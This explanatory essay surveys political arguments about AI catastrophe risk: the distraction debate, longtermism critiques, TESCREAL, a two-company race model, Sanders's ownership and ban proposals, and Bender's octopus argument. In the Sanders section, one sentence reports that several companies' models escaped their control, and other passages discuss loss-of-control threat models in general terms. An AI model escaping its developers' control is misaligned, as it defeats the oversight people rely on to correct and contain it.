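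A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and some would look true by chance. Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but only one is clearly different from zero.

The negative effect is harder to dismiss than the paper's title implies. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the third study, but that study was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one from each category. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the title, saying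 that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The finding did not come from a safety advocate, though. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Hoes calling the catastrophe "sci-fi doom".

Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Häggström cites an earlier experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which reading about AI safety made people more willing to support action on the concerns of AI ethics. A few alarming headlines therefore probably do not displace ordinary readers' worries about bias or jobs. But the participants answered straight after reading, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas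 a committee chair with limited time has to choose between them.

The fullest early evidence on institutions is a late 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues cite. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, examined what happened to AI ethics after extinction risk became news that spring. Critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. In Google searches, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright, and a fall of 0.1 in interest in the search term "AI ethics". These estimates assume that nothing else affected both sets of searches, which Grunewald concedes is false.

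Funding for AI ethics did not disappear either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. All this rules out a collapse in 2023, but the field might have grown faster without the competition, and foundations were probably discussing the August grants before the extinction statement.

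The time governments give to each kind of risk is the hardest to measure. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophe and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other bodies already dealt with present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, leaves open whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in agenda-setting, funding or regulation, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

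### AlgorithmWatch's version

AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation in Berlin and Zurich, makes a version of the objection that no survey could refute. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from 2025 or later, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI carries long-term risks and that work on them could in theory help with present ones. They think the two aims conflict because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

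They object to ranking causes by the expected number of lives saved. If ten trillion people could live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives on average, which is more than any hospital could. Once a funder reasons like this, almost no present harm will take priority, even if attention happens to be well divided this year. Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, whereas people can test the odds of a coin toss by counting results. They also say the method favours dangers with short causal chains. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat, but nobody knows how to put a number on that. The method also leaves out rights, which most people think a government may not violate just because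 doing so would save more lives in total.

They also blame a kind of determinism. If everyone assumes that superintelligence is coming, the only remaining question is how to make it safe, and citizens never get to decide whether they want it.

This is a serious criticism of longtermism, but most warnings about AI don't depend on longtermism. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Five percent of the eight billion people alive today is 400 million, without counting anyone unborn. Müller and Spielkamp would reply, correctly, that the 5 percent comes from a poll of guesses. But a government that took the guess even half seriously would have reason to act on ordinary grounds of public safety. The charge of determinism fits some AI executives well, but not people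 who demand a pause or a ban, since they must believe that governments can stop the technology.

Müller and Spielkamp have firmer evidence of influence. They put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million and report that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The money probably would not have gone to AI ethics otherwise, because Open Philanthropy's other large causes were in areas such as malaria and farm animals. But a Senate office has few advisers on AI, so a foundation that pays for one affects which problems the senator hears about.

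### Extinction as marketing

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is immensely powerful. According to the marketing objection, this claim attracts investors and makes governments reluctant to restrain the industry for fear of falling behind their rivals. The objection also holds that executives become the experts whom ministers consult, and that talk of future danger keeps them from being questioned about harm their products have already done.

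*Nature*'s editors emphasized this argument in 2023. The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians benefit too, because a summit about the end of the world draws attention away from their record on present problems. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and invested in it before they began warning about it. Müller and Spielkamp argued that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits continue if the machine stays under control, and nobody will be left to miss them if it doesn't.

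Another version of the charge is that the companies want regulation. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models, and an established company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can. The right makes a similar charge. This version is hard to reconcile with the complaint that extinction talk weakens calls for regulation. Both could be true if companies wanted light rules that they had largely written themselves, but critics would then need to show which rules the companies asked for and who would have gained from them.

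Swoboda and colleagues accept few of the causal steps. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They note that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are rich and well connected, and that tobacco and energy companies used their position to play risks down. They also consider frightening the public a risky way to avoid regulation. They mention a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the American financial regulator, which alleged that the company's contracts stopped staff from telling officials about safety risks. A company that saw such warnings as good publicity would have had little reason to suppress them, although it might well enjoy vague talk about the future and dislike specific reports about its own products.

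Industry leaders also disagreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta and a former British deputy prime minister, said speculative dangers should not crowd out present ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate an absurd use of people's time. It is odd that these two called the warnings a distraction if the warnings were such good marketing. The marketing explanation also can't account for Hinton, who gave up his job, or Wiener and Good, who had nothing to sell. It is more convincing about how companies have used the warnings than about where the warnings came from. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, for example, signed a statement that committed them to nothing, two months after declining to sign one that called for a halt to their work.

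### TESCREAL

Critics quoted in *The Washington Post* in 2023 said the claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed that suspicion into a theory. Torres had worked for years on existential risk as a longtermist before turning against the movement. While writing a paper on ideology in AI, the two kept having to list the same overlapping movements after people's names, so they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, and cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres uses Nick Bostrom as an example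 of someone connected to nearly every movement on the list.

The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's paper in April 2024. Their argument, as Jaiswal summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), begins with eugenics. The first wave of eugenicists, from the late nineteenth century, wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and others to have fewer. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped to use genetic engineering and other technology to make changes within a single generation. Early eugenicists also developed transhumanism, and the later movements grew out of it, with many of the same members. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a vision of the future in which a superior intelligence brings either paradise or extinction, and that billionaires attracted to this vision have funded the race to build AGI. They therefore see people who fear extinction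 and people who want to speed up AI as part of one project. DAIR's page on the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, concludes that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability while its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

The link to eugenics is partly real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Globaia's digest of the paper notes that Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a 1990s message to the Extropians' list that called Black people less intelligent and contained a racial slur. Torres also told Truthdig that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, the author best known for his claims about race and IQ. For readers on the left, this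 would be reason enough to distrust the people involved.

It is weaker evidence about their arguments. The most common objection is that the theory relies on guilt by association, as in Gebru's treatment of Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, published an essay on "rogue AI" in May 2023. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Gebru as saying that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her evidence was that he wrote about rogue AI and cited people like Bostrom. But what Bostrom wrote to a mailing list in the 1990s has no bearing on whether Bengio is right about rogue AI. The surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers also support this objection, since they found mostly liberals and social democrats and hardly any conservatives.

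Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with links to effective altruism, concedes more than most defenders do. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine it. Brennan thinks the label “TESCREAL” helps outsiders, who will find the argument between the two men baffling if they don't know about these shared assumptions. The mistake is to treat everyone who takes part in these discussions as a believer in the same ideology, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

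Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres cites this as an example of how rationalists think. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school discuss such puzzles, and that longtermists mostly treat the idea of sacrificing living people for a tiny reduction in risk as a paradox to escape from. In practice, large funders close to effective altruism divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since somebody who thinks AI may kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whatever they believe about future people.

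Some of the criticism came from the left. James Hughes, the transhumanist who wanted governments to make enhancement available to everyone, and Eli Sennesh called the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumped together incompatible philosophies. They asked for a left-wing vision of the future instead. Torres has stood by the theory and still describes the conflict between those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it as a family quarrel. That description appears in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), a Religion News Service newsletter published a month after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco.

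Gebru and Torres also make an argument that is largely independent of the history. They argue that a system meant to do everything is unsafe by design, because it has no definite purpose and so nobody can write adequate tests for it. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres would rather have companies build systems with a defined task. Many AI safety researchers would accept most of this reasoning, since they also think nobody knows how to check what a very general system will do.

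Torres's demands go further than those in the open letter of March 2023. According to Brennan, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research and has proposed slowing or halting technological innovation altogether. Torres also condemned Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a ban. Brennan asks how a government would enforce Torres's moratorium without the threat of force.

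## Is there a left-wing case for taking AI catastrophe seriously?

Critics such as Müller and Spielkamp thought talk of extinction suited the AI companies. In January 2024, the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* ran a cover story that criticized the companies over the same danger. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) observed that socialists had written about biased algorithms and automation but had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. Lovely, a freelance journalist, questioned about three dozen people, including Bengio, Buolamwini and Yudkowsky, according to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter, Obsolete. He disclosed that he had volunteered for effective altruism and once received a grant from one of its funds.

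His reporting supports an argument with six steps:

1. There is a real chance that much more capable AI would cause a catastrophe.
2. A company that builds such AI first can expect to keep much of the profit.
3. If the catastrophe happens, nearly all of the loss falls on people who own no part of the company and never agreed to the risk.
4. A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals.
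5. Companies will therefore take more risk than the public would accept, whatever their executives intend.
6. Only a public authority can make all of them slow down at once.

Economists call the loss in step 3 an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't included in the price. Pollution is the usual example, and most of the list would fit a left-wing critique of the oil industry. Lovely compares the AI companies to ExxonMobil, which knew by 1977 that its product was warming the planet and lied about it. Only step 1 is specific to AI, and Lovely takes it from computer scientists. In a 2022 survey he cites, nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more. A reader who agrees with Whittaker that the danger is a ghost story could accept the other steps and still see no catastrophe to prevent.

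### Two companies in a race

An example with invented numbers shows how steps 2 to 5 fit together. Two companies share a market worth $100 billion. Each can race or go slowly, which is safe. If they make the same choice, they get $50 billion each. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion.

Each company that races adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each company $200 billion and everyone else $20 trillion. One racing company therefore adds an expected loss of $10 billion to each company, and $1 trillion to everyone else. The expected results, in billions of dollars, are:

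| | Company A | Company B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A races | 80 − 10 = 70 | 20 − 10 = 10 | −1,000 |
| Only B races | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 | −1,000 |
| Both race | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 | −2,000 |

If B goes slowly, A gets $70 billion by racing and $50 billion by going slowly. If B races, A gets $30 billion by racing and $10 billion by going slowly. Racing is $20 billion better for A either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get $30 billion each, although both would have preferred the $50 billion each would get if both went slowly.

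The companies could escape the dilemma by merging, but that would not protect anyone else. Suppose racing would bring the merged company an extra $30 billion in sales and add $20 billion to its own expected losses. It would still race, because it would not bear the public's $1 trillion loss. A government could change the result by imposing a $25 billion penalty for racing. Against a slow rival, A would then get $45 billion by racing and $50 billion by going slowly. Against a fast rival, it would get $5 billion by racing and $10 billion by going slowly, so both companies would go slowly. The government would have to impose the penalty before any disaster, because no company could pay damages on that scale and nobody could sue after an extinction.

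Racing earns each company an extra $30 billion before accounting for the risk, so it stops being worthwhile if a company values its own loss in a catastrophe at more than $600 billion. An executive who expected to die might well value it that highly. But an executive who thinks somebody else will build the machine anyway will also think that joining the race adds very little to the danger.

Lovely found real companies behaving much like A and B. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, over objections from staff, one of whom called it a pathological liar. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told an interviewer he doubted that intentions mattered much under such competition.

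OpenAI had tried to protect itself from these pressures by giving control to a non-profit board with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and the entire staff, most of whom threatened to go. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. Lovely notes that the board seems to have acted because it distrusted Altman, not because it saw an immediate danger, so this wasn't a straightforward fight about safety. If it had been, the board would probably have found investors and staff just as hard to resist.

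Step 6 is the most doubtful, because governments can also race. Altman told senators in 2023 that if America slowed down, China might move faster. Lovely answered with a 2023 estimate that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind, but that estimate is out of date. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models. A country that slows down alone now loses its lead almost at once, so the argument leads to a treaty, as it did for Yudkowsky.

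### Labour that cannot strike

A machine that always obeyed its owner could still do permanent damage, because it could make strikes ineffective. Workers have bargaining power because they can stop production, and they have used that power to win political rights as well as wages. Belgian workers held a general strike in 1893, and within a week parliament extended the vote to all men over 25, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. If machines can do nearly every job more cheaply, a strike will no longer stop production.

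In the 2026 book *Obsolete*, Lovely describes artificial general intelligence as a machine that produces labour itself, where earlier machines produced goods, and calls the attempt to build it "an inequality engine". Altman similarly wrote in 2021 that "even more power will shift from labor to capital". Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a perfectly efficient market economy would eventually have no people in it, because people are inefficient at making money. Cotra thought that if humans liked the result, it would be because they used their initial power to shape the system. On this view, workers must secure their share before the machines arrive, because they will have little to bargain with afterwards.

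This would make mass unemployment an existential risk in its own right if most of humanity permanently lost its influence, and it would reconnect Wiener's two warnings. But people without jobs could still vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil with few workers and is still a democracy. However, Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found the oil, and rulers elsewhere have often used oil money to ignore people they had no need to tax.

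The argument also depends on a forecast that failed in the 1960s. Supporters say this time is different because the new machines could do any new jobs too. Evidence from the American labour market was still inconclusive in late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, but hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

### Power beyond the reach of voters

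Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a better strategist, lobbyist and hacker than any government that tried to restrain them. Building one takes so much capital that few could attempt it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that capital-intensive AI is anti-democratic for this reason. *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, a blog post from the AI safety group AISIG, applies the political theorist Robert Dahl's principle that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal chance to take part in making it. Superintelligence would affect everyone, but at present a few companies are deciding whether to build it.

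Promises from those companies are a poor substitute for a vote. OpenAI pledged to cap investors' returns at a hundred times their money and give any further profit to its non-profit arm. In an interview for This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely pointed out that nothing forced the company to share that profit with the world. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

People who fear concentrated power assume that AI will obey its owner, while people who fear losing control assume that it won't. The public loses in both cases. Changing the owner might be enough if the AI is obedient, but if it isn't, a public owner could lose control of it as easily as a private one.

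### How Sanders connects jobs, oligarchy and extinction

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, came to the issue of human extinction through his concern about jobs. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, published by his office in October 2025, warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The report estimated that 89 percent of fast-food workers and 40 percent of registered nurses could lose their jobs. These are rough guesses that his staff produced with the help of ChatGPT.

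Soon afterwards, Sanders's *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* listed questions for Congress to answer. It began with who should be in charge of the change to an AI world, went on to jobs, privacy, loneliness, electricity and robot soldiers, and ended with whether humans could lose control of the planet. His 2026 Fox News article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, also left loss of control until last. Most of it concerned employers, who could cut labour costs by 80 to 90 percent with machines that need no health care and never form a union. Sanders compared the industry's promises to those companies made for the trade deals of the 1990s, before they closed factories and moved production abroad.

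The ownership of AI connects these worries. In Sanders's account, a handful of billionaires want to replace workers to become richer and more powerful, and the same motive drives them to build machines they may be unable to control. Their money is also why nobody stops them. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, written for *The Wall Street Journal*, put the industry's spending to prevent regulation at more than $185 million.

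In a Senate speech on 22 June 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders also argued that the public should own half of the largest AI companies, because the industry had built its models from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations without permission or payment. He valued this stake at $7 trillion and wanted to pay out 5 percent a year, or about $1,000 for each American. A commission of seven would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt ordinary people. In 1949, Wiener had offered Reuther's union a choice between taking a share of the machines and trying to suppress them. Sanders asked for both, since he also wanted to halt the construction of data centres until the government had safeguards in place.

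In August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported models escaping their control, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg. His letter, as quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, asked them to keep their earlier promises and pause. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he told the Senate on 2 December that he was "increasingly terrified". He said that every state would close a restaurant whose food made customers sick, but Congress was allowing a product that experts thought might kill everyone. He granted that the experts might be wrong but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Loss of control, which he had put at the end of his list a year earlier, had become his main reason for a ban.

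Sanders says he is no expert, and his case for the danger relies on statements by Hinton, Bengio and the companies' own executives. He also treats Musk's prediction that AI will replace all jobs as an admission, while many left-wing critics would call it a sales pitch. His remedies also don't fit together perfectly. A commission with half the votes could make the companies take the public's losses into account, which nothing in the two-company example does. But every American would also receive a yearly payment tied to the value of companies whose most advanced work Sanders wants to pause.

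### Objections from the left

Some leftists reply that capitalism is already the runaway system. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence that pursues one goal regardless of the harm, they are describing their own companies. If he is right, work on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, treats a symptom. Lovely sympathises with the comparison but says he does not find it reassuring. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research organisation, told him that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximise profit. Companies today still depend on people, who can resign, leak documents or go on strike.

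Profit is also not the only thing that can drive a dangerous race. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without a profit motive. Ending capitalism would take longer than the AI companies expect to need to build advanced AI. But the objection is right that alignment alone would not satisfy a socialist, because a system perfectly aligned with its owner would pursue the owner's aims.

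Critics also complain that safety groups depend on the industry's money. Lovely reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million two years before the company set up its for-profit arm. Funding for AI safety start-ups and non-profits reached $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 level. Deborah Raji, an AI ethics researcher, told him that this money lets the safety side push its agenda much more directly. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Moskovitz, made his money at Facebook but was also an early investor in Anthropic.

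Cotra replied that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because companies building something that could kill everyone should face very strict laws. The extinction statement of May 2023 gives her some support, since most of its nearly 700 signatories were academics and none were from Amazon, Apple or IBM. But the funding may still affect which rules safety groups ask for. Anderljung wanted some regulation of the models already in use, but thought it politically easier to regulate ones that did not yet exist. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, called size thresholds that would cover only future models a "massive carveout" for current products.

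Leftists who distrust the police and the army have reason to fear public control of AI as well. Sanders often quotes the billionaire Larry Ellison's prediction that constant recording will keep citizens "on their best behavior", but a government could also do the recording. Sanders has also warned that leaders with robot soldiers might go to war more readily because they would have fewer deaths to explain to voters. Under his plan for public ownership, Congress would nominate the commissioners and the president, who in June 2026 was Trump, would choose among them.

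This objection applies less to a ban than to public ownership, because a ban lets officials stop a data centre without letting them run one. A ban would still have to bind the government that enforced it, and Yudkowsky told Lovely that his treaty would apply to armies and the CIA too. AISIG's post proposes assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to deliberate on AI policy. This would spread power more widely, but such an assembly probably could not inspect a secret military laboratory.

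### The left that wants more automation

Part of the left would rather take control of automation than stop it. In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams demanded full automation, a basic income and a shorter working week. Aaron Bastani, a British writer and co-founder of Novara Media, went further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), arguing that solar power, gene editing, cultured meat and automation were making energy, health, food and labour steadily cheaper. He thought capitalism depended on scarcity and would try to preserve it artificially, so the public should take control and share the abundance. He preferred free housing, transport, education and health care to a basic income, which he thought could become an excuse for dismantling public services.

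Supporters of this position share Sanders's complaint about ownership and, like him, want a shorter working week without loss of pay. They disagree with him about speed, arguing that if automation can free people from work, every year of delay means another year of unnecessary drudgery.

Williams has been cautious about generative AI, though it might seem to be the technology these writers were waiting for. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, a 2025 article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril asked him whether it fitted the book's programme. Williams answered that left-wing full automation would require AI to be "under the control and direction of the people", presumably through a state or an international institution. He also thought a left-wing vision of AI would have to start by recognising that the industry is mainly a financial enterprise. Kayser-Bril was more hostile,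 suggesting that public ownership of AI might be more like owning nuclear waste than owning a nuclear power station.

Kayser-Bril also doubted that generative AI could replace people on any meaningful scale. That view has become harder to defend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (2026) found that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

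More capable machines make the hope of full automation more realistic, but they also make timing more important. Srnicek and Williams wanted a movement strong enough to win a basic income while automation spread. If machines replace workers before that movement is strong enough, it will have to win a basic income without the threat of a strike.

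## Is the left ignoring AI or leading the opposition to it?

Others on the left shared Kayser-Bril's doubt that generative AI could do much. In early 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, that left-wing intellectuals had convinced themselves the technology was fake and were leaving the debate about it to the right.

His main evidence came from four magazines. A writer in The Nation compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about adding two and three. One in The New Republic wrote that chatbots predict the next word and cannot think. A contributor to The New York Review of Books called them plagiarists that rearrange old text, and one in N+1 credited them with "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but not judgement. The novelist Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The quotations are well chosen and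 show that the view was respectable on the left, but they are not a survey of what the magazines published and do not show how many people held it.

Kagan-Kans compares dismissing AI as autocomplete to climate denial. Carbon dioxide warms the planet despite making up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't. Similarly, "it just predicts the next word" describes a mechanism without showing how much it can do. The comparison is good on that point but unfair to the people who call AI autocomplete. Climate sceptics agreed with the oil companies and ignored decades of measurements, whereas these people are contradicting some of the richest companies in the world, in an industry that had recently oversold other products. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't share the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans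 that the industry had damaged its credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies.

Kagan-Kans made an exception for politicians. Sanders was warning about AI, and a strategist for Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, wanted every candidate to have an aggressive plan for regulating it. More Democrats joined them during the year. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of proposals before the midterm elections.

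Kagan-Kans's claim that the right was more alert has held up less well. He had praised conservative magazines for understanding the technology better than their left-wing counterparts. By September, Day (2026), a senior editor at The American Conservative, was complaining in *The Left Is Right About AI* of a "developing right-wing consensus" that fear of AI was foolish. Day sided instead with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein.

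### Winning the public

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cited polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, popular state laws on AI, and the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, which were partly meant to stop studios using AI against them. He gave much of the credit to left-wing critics, including unions that attacked the way managers use AI, environmental groups that objected to its electricity use, and artists who opposed the use of their work without permission. Merchant admitted that AI executives had also contributed to the opposition by promising to automate everyone's job.

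Merchant (2026) found more evidence in the midterm elections. In *A generative election*, he counted 41 ballot measures on data centres, and voters sided against data centres in all but one. Several candidates backed by Leading the Future, an industry fund, also lost. Adam Kovacevich, an industry lobbyist, pointed out that AI and data centres were rated lowest of five issues in an exit poll, at 23 percent. Merchant thought 23 percent was high, but agreed that most voters were probably talking more about the economy and Trump.

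Kagan-Kans and Merchant were partly arguing about different things. Kagan-Kans asked whether intellectuals describe the technology accurately, while Merchant asked whether the public opposes the companies. A movement can win votes against data centres even if it describes the technology inaccurately. But some of the public's hostility comes from a fear that Merchant rejects. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

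Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, found Merchant persuasive but mostly sided with the critics. She thinks it makes no political difference whether AI is about to match human intelligence, because it is already changing society. In her view, the public turned against the industry largely because its billionaires talk like villains. She says conservatives talk about what AI does to people's children, relationships and sense of self, while progressives respond with "governance frameworks and economic theories". She argues that people who dismiss AI as unimportant can't tell a moving story about it.

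Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, also thought the left lacked a programme. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, he complained that progressives call the technology useless and then warn that plutocrats will use it to oppress the world. He wanted them to decide what to ask for. They could try to preserve jobs that machines do more cheaply, for the sake of dignity and political power, or accept automation and tax it to give everyone an income. Some technology billionaires already seem eager to pay for social peace in this way, so he advised the left to consider how such a bargain would affect the balance of power between classes.

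Douthat also asked whether the left would defend the special status of human beings, since many of its academics have spent decades questioning the idea of human nature. He was grateful that progressives who dismiss AI often do so because they believe people are more than machines.

Freddie deBoer, a left-wing writer who had answered an earlier column by Douthat, thought AI was already getting plenty of attention. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argued that people who expect AI to bring extinction or utopia had already won over the press but refused to admit it. Douthat reports deBoer's view that a truly great change would not need advertising, and replies that such a change might arrive as a flood, so it would be wise to think about it beforehand.

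### The argument about meaning

The angriest reply to Kagan-Kans was *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, by the critic Gita Jackson in Aftermath. Jackson's leftist friends love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. They ask whether AI improves their lives and livelihoods, and Jackson thinks that so far it hasn't for anyone who doesn't stand to get rich from it. Silicon Valley promised that machines would do the drudgery, but people ended up working more.

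Jackson also defended Emily Bender, whom Kagan-Kans considers the main source of the autocomplete view. Kagan-Kans had argued that predicting the next word stops being simple when a system does it trillions of times. Jackson answered that it is "still math". That is true, but it does little to resolve the disagreement, because everything a computer does consists of simple operations repeated many times.

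Bender's own argument is more careful. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate with it. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Such a system is trained on the words, but not on the speakers' intentions or the things the words refer to, so they conclude that it "cannot in principle" learn meaning, however much text it processes.

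They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then the person on the other island is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what the words refer to.

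*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the ensuing debate, says the argument has sometimes caused "outright confusion". This may be because the story combines a philosophical claim with a prediction. If meaning depends on a link to intentions that text alone cannot supply, no performance could prove that the octopus understands. But an experiment can settle whether it could give useful advice about the bear.

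Bender and Koller tried the experiment on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It gave useless advice about the bear and could not complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". They argued that no pure language model could do such sums. But a few weeks before their paper appeared, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. This disproved their prediction about arithmetic but not their philosophical claim.

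### The predictions in late 2026

Six years later, an AI system helped solve the most famous problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

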